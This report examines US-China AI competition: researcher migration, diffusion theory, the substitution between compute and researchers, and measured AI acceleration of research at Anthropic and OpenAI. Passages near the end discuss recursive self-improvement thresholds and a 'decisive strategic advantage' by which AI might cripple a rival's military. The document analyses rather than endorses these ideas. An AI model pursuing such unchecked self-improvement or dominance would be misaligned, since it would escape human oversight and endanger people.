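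In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, adding DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 31 of them, the Key Team, had contributed to all seven papers. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, but only ten of the Key Team had. Key Team members were therefore more likely than their colleagues to have spent time abroad, and the 80 authors with American experience were the most cited group. China can now staff most of a leading laboratory with people it trained itself, but DeepSeek is also the best evidence of how much foreign training still matters.

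These career histories depend on the accuracy of OpenAlex's catalogue. The current affiliations that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. Several people often share the same Chinese name when it is written in Latin letters, so OpenAlex may have merged some DeepSeek authors with namesakes in other fields. Such errors would make the DeepSeek authors appear to have more foreign affiliations and citations than they do. On the other hand, a catalogue of publications doesn't record time in the United States for anyone who studied there without publishing.

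Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls and spending on compute can't by themselves protect the American lead, and that the United States trains researchers who then leave. Most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience ended up in China, but their study began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so it was bound to find many returnees. It can show that American universities helped train some of DeepSeek's staff, but not what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States.

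Other analysts see DeepSeek as a lesson in efficiency but dispute that it makes compute less important. DeepSeek itself said that the $6 million covered only the final training run. According to Zegart and Johnston, outside experts put the company's true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. Spending on that scale makes DeepSeek poor evidence that a laboratory can manage without large amounts of compute.

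A better training method works as a multiplier on chips. As a rough approximation:

effective compute = number of chips × efficiency of the method

Doubling its efficiency gives a team as much effective compute as doubling its chips. But a rival with ten times as many chips gains ten times as much effective compute by adopting the same method. DeepSeek published its methods, so rivals can use them.

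The two readings are compatible. DeepSeek's researchers had the talent to reduce the compute they needed to reach a given level of performance. Nothing in the case suggests that they would not have done better with more chips, and Liang's complaints to investors about compute imply that he thinks they would have. Economists have tried to measure directly how far researchers can substitute for chips.

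### What companies pay

In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was offering some AI researchers pay packages of $100 million, Mint reported. That June he named 11 researchers joining the company's new Superintelligence Lab. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a memo described by *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

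Chinese companies have since begun to compete on pay. When Meta said in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff, Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, booked a trip to California to recruit some of them. He told Mint that some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley pay, which is worth more in China because living there costs less. Sun has an interest in saying so, but Damien Ma, who does not, also said that Chinese pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, in an interview cited in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report.

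Meta's $100 million offer to a researcher shows how much the company thought one more researcher was worth, which can't be worked out from its total spending on staff. The offer is hard to explain unless Meta believed that a few researchers would change its results and that spending the same money on more chips would not improve them as much.

When Meta hires from an American rival, however, the United States has the same number of researchers as before, and Meta may be paying partly for the rival's loss. Its offers therefore measure how much competing companies want these researchers, not how much they are worth to the country. A government should care more about researchers who move between countries, but it has much less to offer them than Meta does. Even the signing bonuses of over $400,000 in Chinese state-backed recruitment packages are tiny beside Meta's top offers. States that want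 elite researchers mostly have to rely on companies to pay them.

Pay is also only one reason people move. Returnees told Mint that they found it harder to reach leadership positions in the United States as Chinese people, and some wanted more professional freedom. Others move for access to equipment and suppliers. Will Wang, who worked on the Apple Watch in California, left in 2018 and later founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen because the engineers and suppliers were in China. He told CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI, but that hardware was different. A country's material strengths can therefore attract talented people whom its recruiters never approached.

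### Where elite researchers train and work

Most figures on the movement of AI researchers come from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, counted authors of accepted papers by the country of their first degree, which it used as a proxy for where they came from. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported that authors with Chinese first degrees rose from about 100 (14 percent) in 2009 to nearly 1,000 (a quarter) in 2018. MacroPolo later turned the work into its Global AI Talent Tracker, with editions for 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Ma and Yang have continued the series at Carnegie China.

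| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |

The 2019 figures come from a sample of 675 authors and the 2025 figures from 10,280, about 40 percent of that year's total. Published figures for 2022 differ slightly. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts that year's shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. The change since then is much larger than that discrepancy. The Economist analyzed about 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found that 51 percent had started out in China and 12 percent in the United States, according to VnEconomy's Vietnamese summary, *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. The share for China is lower than Carnegie's 57 percent,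 but the trend is the same.

China gained mainly by keeping its own graduates. The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this to a booming domestic industry that offers more jobs, and to American visa restrictions. The United States keeps 89 percent of its own graduates, South Korea 77 percent and Europe 60 percent.

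The United States still gains far more from migration. In the 2025 sample, 2,145 more researchers worked there than had taken their first degrees there, while China had 1,729 fewer. Together with the shares above, these numbers suggest that about two-thirds of researchers working in the United States took their first degree elsewhere. In China the figure is roughly 2 percent, or about a hundred people in the sample.

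In October 2026 the New York Times summed up the imbalance in one ratio, in an article that also ran as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Carnegie's 2025 sample had 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China. The ratio compares how many people are in each place, whenever they arrived, though some reports have described it as a ratio of moves in a single year. In 2022 it was 46 to 1, but the fall may mean little. About 1,800 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2025 sample worked outside China, so a ratio of 30 to 1 implies at most some 60 people of American origin in China. The 2022 figure came from a much smaller sample, so a few people more or less would have changed it considerably.

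Researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were then working at American institutions, and checked where they were in late 2025. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be from about 79 to 92 percent. This sample is a far better guide to how many leave than the careers of DeepSeek's staff, because it starts with people who were in the United States rather than people who had joined a Chinese company.

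The few who went back had a large effect. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin returned after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. If a few people matter as much as supporters of the talent case claim, a country that loses 10 percent of its talent could lose much more than 10 percent of its advantage, depending on who leaves.

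The United States is weaker on new arrivals. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that the flow of technology experts into the country was "slowing to a trickle", in the words of AllMind AI's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. Technology experts are a much wider group than NeurIPS authors, for whom the evidence is more mixed. A smaller share of Chinese graduates now go abroad, but there are many more graduates. Researchers of Chinese origin working outside China made up about 20 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2022 and about 18 percent in 2025, calculated from Carnegie's percentages. Their number has probably risen, though, because the conference has grown quickly. It received 38 percent more submissions in 2025 than the year before, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with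 Chinese first degrees rose by 4 percentage points.

The latest American restrictions may not show up in any of these counts yet. Many of the people in the 2025 sample decided where to study or work years earlier, according to experts cited in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*. In a press report on more recent departures, *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining*, McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong (2025) counted at least 85 scientists who had left the United States for full-time posts at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. Only a handful worked on AI, though, and the count doesn't include scientists who moved to the United States.

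It is also doubtful whether NeurIPS authors are the people who decide who leads. Ma and Yang call them the "Navy Seals" of the field, but the 2025 conference had 25,677 of them, dozens of times the 700 people whom Hogarth thought capable of contributing to leading research in 2018. Counting authors also misses people whose employers don't let them publish. Google topped Carnegie's ranking of institutions for 2022, and Peking University topped it for 2025. Peking University may have overtaken Google in talent, or Google may now publish less of its research. Chinese degrees seem less common inside the leading American laboratories than at the conference. About 15 percent of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 had one, according to a count by The Economist that VnEconomy reported.

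If these counts do measure the people who matter most, China's lead in 2025 should eventually produce the world's best models. It had not done so by August 2026, though researchers need time to build them. The trend fits the talent case better. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while China was overtaking the United States in NeurIPS authors, even though the American lead in data centre spending was growing. But smuggled chips and distillation may explain some of the narrowing, and two countries over three years are a very small sample.

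## The case that adoption matters more than either

Some analysts expect the country whose businesses and armed forces adopt AI most widely to gain the most from it, rather than the one with the biggest data centres or the best researchers. Many of them call this widespread adoption "diffusion". The country that benefits needn't be the one that developed the AI. Airbnb, an American company, relies on a model from China's Alibaba for customer service, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Washington think tank's comparison of the two countries' strategies.

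### How a technology makes a country powerful

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. Ding told The Wire China that these technologies keep improving, have uses throughout the economy, and deliver their full benefit only once other technologies have changed to work with them.

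Ding divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion (its spread among users). Innovation may matter most for a new drug, but he thinks diffusion always matters most for a general-purpose technology, because the gains come from thousands of businesses becoming more productive. If enough of them do, the economy grows faster for decades, and that growth eventually supports military and diplomatic power.

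Adoption takes a long time. People first used electricity mainly for lighting, and the largest gains came much later, when factories adopted it. Ding said in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that American productivity began to benefit only four decades after the first dynamo. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), which he co-wrote, predicts that AI will also take decades if it follows the same pattern.

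Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry. The country exports the new product at monopoly prices until others learn to make it, then reinvests the profits. By that theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States in the late twentieth century, because its companies had won commanding shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components.

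Ding argues that Japan did not overtake the United States because Japanese businesses fell far behind American ones in adopting computers, the general-purpose technology of the period. As a result, Japan could not keep its productivity growing fast enough to catch up. He traces the difference largely to education and recruitment. The United States trained and attracted a much broader pool of software engineers, who could make computers useful to ordinary companies.

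Ding accepts that richer countries usually adopt new technologies faster, but Japan was already rich, so income can't easily explain why it lagged. It is harder to show that engineers were the reason. Ding also lists competition between firms and shared technical standards as influences on adoption, and says he emphasised skills partly because they affect everything else. The collapse of Japanese share and property prices in the early 1990s also slowed growth, and had little to do with computers.

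His other two cases are Britain during the first industrial revolution and the United States between 1870 and 1914. American manufacturers were well behind Britain and Germany in chemical innovation, but they were unusually eager to adopt machine tools and interchangeable parts. Someone with a broken rifle could replace the damaged part instead of buying a new rifle, and the same method spread to sewing machines and bicycles.

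Three cases can't establish a general law, and Ding limits his claims. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that in the book he asks how technology would have produced Britain's rise if it was the main cause, and doesn't try to explain that rise completely. Ding (2023) also told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. So even if he is right about growth over decades, AI could give one country a military advantage within a few years.

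The theory applies to AI only if AI is also a general-purpose technology. As evidence that it is, Ding points out that patents in many fields cite AI patents and employers in many industries advertise for people who know about AI. He admits that such technologies are hard to identify in advance.

### Average engineers

If Ding is right, governments should want different people. The talent case depends on a few hundred elite researchers, but Ding told The Wire China that what matters is a country's ability to train "a wide pool of average AI engineers". His example is Yuan Wenkai, who manages automation at a logistics company's warehouse. Yuan graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and would not appear in any count of conference authors.

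A government that accepted this would spend less on recruiting star researchers and more on technical colleges. It might also worry less about researchers who leave, since companies at home can often use what those researchers publish or build abroad. A small country with no leading laboratory could still do well.

Ding judges countries by how widely they spread their training, so he doesn't think China has the advantage over the United States, even though it produces far more science and engineering doctorates. He counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. When he sorted the measures in global technology indexes into innovation and diffusion, China ranked around the top ten in the world for innovation but closer to fortieth for diffusion, partly because its universities have weaker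 links with industry.

The university count is an indirect measure, since a single published researcher shows little about how many students learn to use AI. It also predates the 2025 NeurIPS conference, when more of the authors worked in China than in the United States, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

### Who is ahead in adoption

Ding thinks the United States is better placed. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also argues that adoption decides the outcome but suggests that China may already be years ahead. CSIS compared surveys by SAS and Coleman Parkes, McKinsey and Microsoft, and found that they contradict one another.

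| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys' results differ partly because they ask different questions. None of those in the table measures how far businesses have changed the way they work, which is the focus of Ding's theory. An office where people sometimes ask a chatbot to draft an email may count as a user, just like a factory that has reorganised production. The SAS survey did ask whether organisations had fully implemented AI, and on that question the United States was slightly ahead.

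Evidence on particular technologies is also mixed. China had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, more than five times the American number, but it also has a much larger manufacturing workforce, and many factory robots repeat fixed movements without using AI. American businesses use cloud computing much more, and most companies would get access to AI through the cloud. Ding's explanation is that Beijing can order the construction of high-speed rail and absorb the losses, but a Chinese company will pay for cloud services or expensive software only if it expects to profit.

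### Whether there is a finishing line

Ding calls the competition a "diffusion marathon". He says many American national security officials see it instead as a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he describes their belief that the first country to build AGI will win, and that this will happen within a few years.

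Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, with no single finishing line. These areas include advanced models, computing infrastructure, the technology other countries use, and AI in physical systems such as robots and vehicles. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheap exports and industrial uses.

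Sam Roggeveen raises a similar doubt in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, but uses nuclear weapons to show when being first might matter. If Germany or Japan had built the bomb before the United States, the Second World War would have turned out differently. It is less clear that coming second or third made much difference during the Cold War. So whether being first in AI matters depends on how powerful AI becomes, and on whether the United States and China are fighting for survival or competing for advantage.

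A leader also struggles to keep what it learns secret. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson therefore argue that a leader that speeds up may also speed up its rivals.

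Leads can last longer in other industries. Arbel and Tokson note that countries have kept their advantages in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft for decades, because both depend on industrial capacity and tacit knowledge of manufacturing.

Even if AI competition has no finishing line, it could still favour whichever country has the most compute each year, rather than the one that adopts AI most widely. Kahl calls compute the most significant American advantage, and Arbel and Tokson say policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead through chips, data centres and power generation. They object to treating that lead as a prize that justifies abandoning ordinary regulation, a conclusion that also suits AI companies.

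### Armed forces

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the theory of general-purpose technologies to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as a comparison. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, makes a more immediate argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He writes that new methods reach other countries within months or even weeks through published papers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An army therefore can't rely on having better algorithms than its enemy and has to put new methods to use sooner.

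Dotterrer's timescale of weeks and Ding's of decades are compatible, because a rival laboratory can learn a new method in weeks, but an army or an industry takes much longer to reorganise around it.

National compute totals are a poor guide to this kind of military strength, because a country could own most of the world's data centres and still have few units that can use AI in battle. A ship or forward base may lose contact with distant data centres, especially if an enemy jams its signals, so its AI has to run on local equipment. That requires different, lower-power chips and engineers who can make a large model work on small hardware.

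The Pentagon has ordered the armed forces to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release. Dotterrer supports the aim and warns that every week a model spends in testing or integration gives adversaries time to use the same capability. But testing finds faults that could get soldiers killed, so the army that adopts a model fastest will not always be the most effective.

Dotterrer also thinks the military needs engineers who can adapt existing models more than it needs inventors. The US Army trains some of its officers in machine learning at a centre based at Carnegie Mellon University, and he was in the first group. But these officers have fared worse in promotions than the army as a whole, because their four years of study and technical work conflict with the assignments they need for promotion. If one of them leaves for Google, the number of AI engineers in the United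 States stays the same, but the army loses someone who understands both the software and the battlefield.

China may find it easier to turn civilian AI into weapons because its policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move commercial technology quickly into military use. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, call this a structural advantage and say American agencies lack early access to the newest models and are slow to buy them. Neither they nor Dotterrer show how many Chinese units can use AI well, so the advantage may be mostly theoretical.

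### The reply: a lead that can't be overtaken

Those who expect the frontier to be decisive can accept Ding's history and still say AI is different. AI can help develop better AI, whereas electricity didn't design better generators. If AI also learns to install and run itself in businesses, adoption might take far less than decades.

They often speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to allow world domination. The writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, describes how an AI might provide one, either by disabling an enemy's military command through cyberattacks or by improving itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* adds that such a system might neutralise nuclear deterrents, but it opposes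 racing because China might attack American data centres before the system was ready.

A short delay could matter a great deal if AI improved fast enough. Suppose capability could be measured as a single quantity that doubles at a steady rate, and that a rival follows the same path some months behind:

rival's capability ÷ leader's capability = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles once a year, a rival six months behind has about 71 percent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same rival has less than 2 percent.

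Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI would keep improving at such a rate. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and they expect hardware and electricity to become the limits, which would help China because it adds generating capacity quickly. Rivals could also begin self-improvement soon afterwards. Wang similarly argues that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States may lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. To make a brief lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to disable or subdue its rival. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI could do this to China, since many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks.

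A six-month gap between American and Chinese models might be harmless or disastrous, depending on how much AI improves in that time, so the length of the gap can't settle the disagreement. It would be more useful to know whether a country with slightly older AI, used widely and well, can hold its own against a country with the newest. Military exercises could test this by setting defenders with six-month-old models against attackers with the latest ones. If the defenders usually held out, that would support Ding's view. If they kept losing even when they had integrated their systems well, having the newest models would matter more than he allows.

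The economic test is whether productivity grows faster in countries that use AI widely or in those that develop the best models, and it will take longer to answer. If AI follows the pattern of electricity, the clearest productivity figures may be decades away, but those who expect a decisive lead think the contest will be over in a few years.

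## How far computing power can replace researchers

People who see AI development as a race for resources disagree with those who see it as a race for talent about what a state can do with many chips and few researchers, or the reverse. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another in producing the same result. A state with many chips can get by with few researchers if this elasticity is high, but if it is low, extra chips soon stop helping and the state needs more people.

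### A formula for substitution

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. Economists often use this one when there are two inputs:

Y = [aK^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here Y is research progress, K is compute, L is research labour, a is the weight on compute (between 0 and 1) and s is the elasticity of substitution. The formula is undefined when s is 1, because it would require dividing by zero, but as s approaches 1 the result approaches K^a × L^(1−a). When a is 0.5, that equals √(K × L).

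Suppose a is 0.5 and a state starts with one unit of compute and one of research labour, which gives an output of 1. The state then multiplies its compute by ten without hiring anyone. The table shows its new output and how much it would gain by then doubling either input.

| Elasticity (s) | Output after tenfold compute | Gain from then doubling compute | Gain from then doubling researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
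| 2 | 4.3 | 73% | 21% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5% | 83% |

When s is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). Extra compute shrinks the first term, but the second stays at 0.5 as long as L is 1, so output can never exceed 2. When s is 2, output has no upper limit, and a hundred times the original compute raises it to about 30.

A state with many chips and few researchers should therefore keep buying chips if s is 2, but recruit if s is 0.5. The example gives both inputs the same weight, so the results are the same when chips and researchers are swapped. A state with ten times the researchers and no more chips reaches 4.3 if s is 2, so its researchers largely make up for the shortage of chips. If s is 0.5, it reaches only 1.8, and further recruiting will barely help until it gets more chips.

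If computing power and researchers are poor substitutes for each other (a low elasticity of substitution), a chip embargo does more damage to a country with many researchers, because they can't make up for the missing compute. Recruiting also becomes more valuable to a country that already has the chips. An American official who believed the elasticity was low would have reason to restrict China's access to chips and to welcome its researchers.

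The formula is unreliable at the extremes. With s at 2, it gives a state with no compute an output of 0.25, which makes no sense for AI. s is better read as a measure of how easily chips and researchers can replace each other near the quantities developers use now.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate s from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

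Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs replace each other easily, companies should respond by using a lot more compute per employee. If they don't, the mix should hardly change. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula above implies:

ln(K/L) = s × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by s percent. Whitfill and Wu estimated s at 2.58, which would make chips a very good replacement for researchers.

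They then changed how they measured compute. A laboratory usually needs to test an idea at close to the size of its largest models, and those models keep growing, so the second version counts how many experiments of that size a company can run instead of its total research compute. This time the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

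The two results conflict because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest models need four times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Over the period, the cost of such experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. Based on the price of compute, companies appear to be switching to the input that got cheaper, but based on the price of a large experiment, they appear to be paying more for something they couldn't do without.

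Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two estimates. They say the first has better data, but that if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. The second estimate, which does account for model size, is consistent with the CSET survey, in which heavy users of compute worried most about getting enough.

Both estimates have a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, using a fixed ratio assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of that version's equation, so the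 model's near-perfect fit is no evidence that it is right.

The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but inputs replace each other easily only when the estimate is above 1.

The estimates therefore cover every row of the table above, so a government can't use them to decide whether to buy chips or recruit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings "inconclusive". The paper suggests that laboratories give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

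### When chips do the research

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, and they assumed that until then all research labour was human. If AI can do research, chips can supply labour as well as experiments. In their model, total research labour becomes:

L = human researchers + (efficiency of the algorithms × compute used to run AI researchers) ÷ (compute that one AI researcher needs)

This changes the worked example. Take the state with ten units of compute, one unit of human labour and an elasticity of 0.5. When it used all its compute for experiments, its output was 1.8. Suppose that one unit of compute can run AI researchers who do as much as its whole human workforce. If the state uses half its compute that way, it has five units of compute for experiments and six units of labour, five AI and one human, and its output rises to about 5.5. The ceiling of 2 no longer applies, because the state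 can use compute to supply either input. The talent race would then become a resource race, even though experiments and research labour would still be poor substitutes for each other.

A state with few chips would gain much less. Its automated researchers would need the same chips as its experiments, so running more of one would mean running fewer of the other.

The example assumes that AI can do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, models what happens when it can't. It treats research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets AI do more research per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Only the second effect removes the need for researchers, because the first leaves the human tasks as a limit. The model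 leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would slow progress instead.

### How much research AI does so far

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research and development its AI model, Claude, carries out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at either AL4 or AL3, the level where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None is at AL5, where the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution itself.

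Anthropic built the index from its own records, such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it. It also measures how the company does its work, and a task that Claude leads may not matter much for the next model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would have finished in one, or wouldn't have bothered to do.

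The cost gives a better idea of how much research labour computing power already provides. The median OpenAI researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 worth of AI processing a day at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to about $150,000, comparable to a good professional salary. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. These figures overstate what OpenAI spends if its prices include a profit.

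People still have to step in often. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents also do very little high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. By August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as those employees. If agents spend most of their time waiting, running more of them on more chips will add little until people can answer faster or agents need fewer answers.

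Judgement may not stay a human strength for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time. The lead is modest and comes from selected decisions, but those decisions involve choosing what to try next, a skill that supporters of the talent case say chips can't supply.

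### Whether research is getting faster

Handing a quarter of the work to AI does not make research a quarter faster, since the remaining work may delay the whole project. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

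The most detailed outside evidence came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed staff and saw internal data on training, computing capacity and unreleased models. An Argentine news report, Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, gives the main figures. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, and concluded that growth in computing capacity did not explain the speed-up.

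METR's figure is compatible with Anthropic's earlier judgement. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is less than double. The two also used different baselines, since Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared two periods.

METR's estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve faster than on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drove the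 speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

METR's conclusion about computing capacity counts against the resource case less than it first appears to, because the AI that sped up the research also runs on chips. A laboratory can therefore speed up its research by reassigning chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. National totals of compute would not show such a shift.

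McCandlish's reason for the redactions suggests that know-how still matters. If chips were enough, a rival would gain little from knowing how Anthropic uses them.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A laboratory that becomes twice as fast may simply stay twice as fast. The balance between chips and researchers would change much more if each better model sped up work on the next one by enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and define it as acceleration that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their model it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

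return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort to improve them have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on AI at about 6.5, measuring AI by Epoch's index of general capability. For the product of all three numbers to exceed 1, the effect of AI on research effort must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on Epoch's index would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

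Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point in a model's score has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower.

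The gap between 9 and 15 percent is less reassuring than it looks. The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, so the return on the last few could be much higher, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. The threshold is uncertain too. They list one estimate that the efficiency of algorithms improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent, if everything else stayed the same. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, the threshold would be higher than 15 percent. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

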